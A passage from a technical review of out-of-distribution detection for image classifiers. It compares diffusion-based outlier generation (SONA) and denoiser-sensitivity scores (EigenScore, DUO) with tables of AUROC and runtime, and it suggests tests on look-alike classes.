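MoodCat's scorer learns mostly from crude mismatches. Adding unlabelled Tiny ImageNet pictures helps mainly with dissimilar images. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, doing so lowers FPR95 from 26.12% to 6.86% on textures but only from 42.32% to 39.92% on CIFAR-100.

The extra examples may need to be closer to the known classes. *Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes SONA, a method for generating such images. SONA adds a random amount of noise to an image from a known class, then removes the noise with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. In the process, it replaces the main object but tries to keep the surroundings.

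To find the main object, SONA uses the difference between the noise estimates with and without a label, $\psi(y) = \epsilon(x_t, y) - \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing)$. Let $M_S(y)$ mark the parts of the picture where this difference is largest, and $M_N(y)$ the parts where it is smallest. For a known label $y$ and a new label $y'$, the guidance is

$$\Delta = -M_S(y)\odot\psi(y) + M_N(y)\odot\psi(y) + M_S(y')\odot\big(1-M_N(y)\big)\odot\psi(y').$$

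The negative term removes the known object, the next term preserves the surroundings, and the last term adds the new object without changing the surroundings. In one of the paper's examples, an airliner replaces a barn.

Yoon and colleagues then train a classifier to assign each of these outliers equal probabilities across all known classes. They also penalise the classifier if an outlier's features share too much information with those of its source image. At test time, they use the Energy score. The following results use 200 ImageNet classes as the known data.

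| Training outliers | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.50% | 90.86% |
| Real photographs | 84.84% | 89.02% |
| VOS | 82.51% | 91.00% |
| NPOS | 79.40% | 94.49% |
| DreamOOD | 80.62% | 92.29% |
| SONA | 88.38% | 95.87% |

VOS and NPOS create outliers near the boundary of the known data in a network's feature space rather than in the image. VOS samples from the unlikely edges of each known class, and NPOS starts from known examples near the boundary. DreamOOD generates whole images from random noise. Compared with the detector trained without outliers, NPOS and DreamOOD both do better on far-OOD data but worse on near-OOD data. Outliers near the boundary in feature space evidently don't necessarily help the classifier distinguish similar classes.

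SONA's control over the surroundings seems to matter most. When Yoon and colleagues applied guidance to the whole image, near-OOD AUROC was 82.85%, barely better than with no outliers. The choice of new label mattered much less. Random labels and labels close in meaning to the known classes both gave 88.38%, while distant ones gave 87.31%.

Much of the similarity between cattle and horses, however, is in the animals themselves. SONA keeps the field but tries to remove the horse, including the legs and tail that a cow also has. Some outliers probably retain a few of these parts because the process sometimes starts with little noise. A better outlier for this problem would keep most of the horse's body and change only the head.

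SONA adds no computation at test time, when only the classifier runs. Most of the extra computation goes into generating one outlier for each training image beforehand. Its outliers could also serve as mismatched examples for MoodCat's scorer, but Yoon and colleagues used them only to train a classifier.

### Sensitivity as a second signal

A diffusion model can reconstruct an OOD image accurately and still be uncertain about it. *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this uncertainty by slightly changing the noisy image and checking how much the denoised result changes. A large change suggests that several different clean images could have produced the noisy one.

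For an ideal denoiser $D$, this sensitivity has an exact relation to uncertainty. If $x_t$ is the image plus noise of variance $\sigma_t^2$, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}[x \mid x_t] = \sigma_t^2\,\nabla D(x_t).$$

The left side describes how much the possible clean images vary, and $\nabla D$ describes how the output responds to small changes in the input. EigenScore adds up the largest eigenvalues of this matrix, which measure the uncertainty in the directions where it is greatest. For a direction $v_k$ and a small step $c$, it estimates the eigenvalue as

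$$\lambda_k \approx \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2c}\,\|D(x_t + cv_k) - D(x_t - cv_k)\|.$$

Shoushtari and colleagues also argue that denoising error should be higher on average for OOD images than for known ones, but this isn't generally true. Their proof compares two denoisers on the same data, whereas a detector applies one denoiser to two kinds of data, one of which may be easier to denoise. In their own experiments, the eigenvalues worked better than the error. Across 12 pairs of datasets, EigenScore had an average AUROC of 83.4%, compared with 65.2% for squared error with the same settings.

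DUO, from Javid and colleagues, measures sensitivity inside the denoiser instead of at its output, because later layers can cancel a response that is visible in earlier layers. It changes the noisy image in 32 random directions and uses the three largest eigenvalues of the responses. The score is a weighted sum of this sensitivity and the reconstruction error, both standardised on known images. DUO selects the layer and the weight using known images and rotated or flipped copies of them, so it needs no OOD data.

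The table gives AUROC for the CIFAR pair in both directions.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 known, CIFAR-100 OOD | CIFAR-100 known, CIFAR-10 OOD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DDPM-OOD | 61.8% | 46.2% |
| EigenScore | 88.0% | 64.2% |
| DUO, reconstruction error only | 60.1% | 52.4% |
| DUO, sensitivity only | 86.1% | 63.3% |
| DUO, both | 87.6% | 65.7% |

Sensitivity accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Combining it with reconstruction error adds 1.5 points in one direction and 2.4 in the other. The difference between DUO and EigenScore is too small to rank them. With 500 known and 500 OOD images per test, DUO's AUROC has a standard error of about 1.1 points in the first column and 1.7 in the second, by a standard approximation.

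Sensitivity also falls well short of solving the problem. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, its score of 65.7% is well below the 77.2% that Jiang and colleagues report for Energy, though Energy needs a classifier trained with labels. DUO has a similar problem with data other than images. Javid and colleagues tested it on recorded movements of simulated robots. The known data came from a mixture of skill levels and the OOD data from a moderately skilled robot. AUROC was between 51.3% and 57.9%, but rose to between 86.9% and 99.1% when they swapped the known and OOD data.

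None of these diffusion models uses a class label, and adding one may reduce the benefit. In the two-sheet model, a denoiser without a label is most sensitive midway between the sheets, where the image could have come from either known class. A label removes that uncertainty, so the ideal denoiser's sensitivity across the sheets is zero for both known and OOD images.

This suggests measuring sensitivity without the label and redrawing the image with the label. A diffusion model trained for classifier-free guidance can do both, so DiffGuard could in principle add the sensitivity measurement without another generator. However, the prediction comes from an idealised model, and the combination is untested.

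### Adding a classifier's score

Combining DiffGuard with a separate detector is simpler, but has so far helped little on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, adding DiffGuard to an ensemble of ordinary classifiers raises AUROC from 89.97% to 90.40%. Adding Energy to DiffGuard raises AUROC from 89.88% to 89.93%. Both combinations still have an FPR95 above 50%.

Javid and colleagues derive a formula for how much a second score can help. For each score, let $\Delta$ be the difference between the OOD and known averages, measured in standard deviations of the known images. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores on known images, the best weighted sum has a difference $d$ given by

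$$d^2 = \Delta_1^2 + \frac{(\Delta_2 - \rho\Delta_1)^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

Suppose the main score has $\Delta_1 = 1.5$ and the weaker one has $\Delta_2 = 0.3$. If they are uncorrelated, the combination reaches only 1.53. If their correlation is 0.2, the weaker score adds nothing. If it is $-0.37$, about what Javid and colleagues measured between DUO's two scores on CIFAR-100, the combination reaches 1.76.

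A second score is therefore most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first, even if it is weak by itself. On CIFAR-10, DiffGuard is a poor complement to Energy because both scores depend on the protected classifier. Both are likely to accept a cow that the classifier confidently labels a horse. A score from an independent encoder would be more likely to catch the mistake.

READ has a similar limitation. READ-ED's average AUROC over nine OOD datasets is 97.2% using only the distance to the nearest known class and 97.5% after adding reconstruction error. Reconstruction error alone has an AUROC of 59.1%.

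### Running costs

Detectors that work with features are hundreds of times faster than those that redraw images with a diffusion model.

| Detector | Images per second |
| --- | --- |
| Likelihood of features | 1,500, after feature extraction |
| Layer-wise reconstruction | about 960 to 1,000 |
| DUO | 3.6 |
| DiffGuard, classifier-free | 0.5 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.3 |
| EigenScore | 0.1 |
| DiffGuard, classifier-guided | 0.05 |

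These speeds come from different graphics cards and test conditions, so only large differences are meaningful. Javid and colleagues processed one image at a time on an A100 card and measured 3.62 seconds per image for DDPM-OOD. Yang, Cheng and colleagues report 11.4 images per second for the same method, about 40 times as fast. Processing images in batches may account for much of that difference.

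The likelihood model also trains quickly, completing 200 passes through the features in about 12 minutes on one RTX 4090. DUO needs a diffusion model of the known images, which can take a lot of compute to train or be impractical when there are few images. MoodCat's networks are small enough that redrawing an image several times should still be practical, while DiffGuard needs another long denoising run for each extra label.

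### What builders could try

The evidence suggests three changes to a class-conditioned detector, none of which has a published test on look-alike classes with MoodCat or DiffGuard.

**A detector can redraw the image under several plausible labels and compare the errors.** C2AE already tries every label but keeps only the smallest error. A real horse should be much easier to redraw as a horse than as a deer, while an unknown animal with features of both may fit the two labels about equally well. In the two-sheet model, the errors under the two labels differ by $w^2$ for a real horse and by $0.80w^2$ for an image a tenth of the way from the horse sheet to the deer sheet.

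Comparing errors across labels should also cancel errors unrelated to the class, such as those from a badly drawn background. But it also cancels the error from horns if they fit neither label, so the detector still needs the smallest error as a separate signal. The comparison also won't help if the unknown animal resembles a horse and no other known class. Järve and colleagues found that comparing five labels improved near-OOD detection on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, but they compared errors in denoising features, not in redrawing images.

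A builder could train the scorer on similar classes held out from the known set. For example, they could remove deer from CIFAR-10, train the classifier and generator on the other nine classes, and have the classifier label the deer. It would probably label many of them "horse". Redrawing those deer as horses would give the scorer examples of an unknown animal under its most plausible label, which random wrong labels rarely provide. The builder could repeat this with other classes, such as cats or trucks, before training the final generator on all ten.

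The errors on held-out classes could also help set the threshold, in place of the random mismatches that C2AE uses. SONA's results are indirect evidence that harder examples help, but they may not help with every similar class. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, a network that learned to reject cups could also reject bottles, but not hamsters. A scorer trained on deer might learn to detect antlers but still fail to flag a cow. Builders should therefore keep some similar classes out of this training and use them only for testing.

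**Reporting errors for each unknown class** requires no new model. If a detector accepts 55 of the 100 cattle images in the CIFAR-100 test set, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish a serious failure from a false acceptance rate of 10%. Builders should choose the look-alike classes before running the test, because the worst result among 100 classes will look bad partly by chance.
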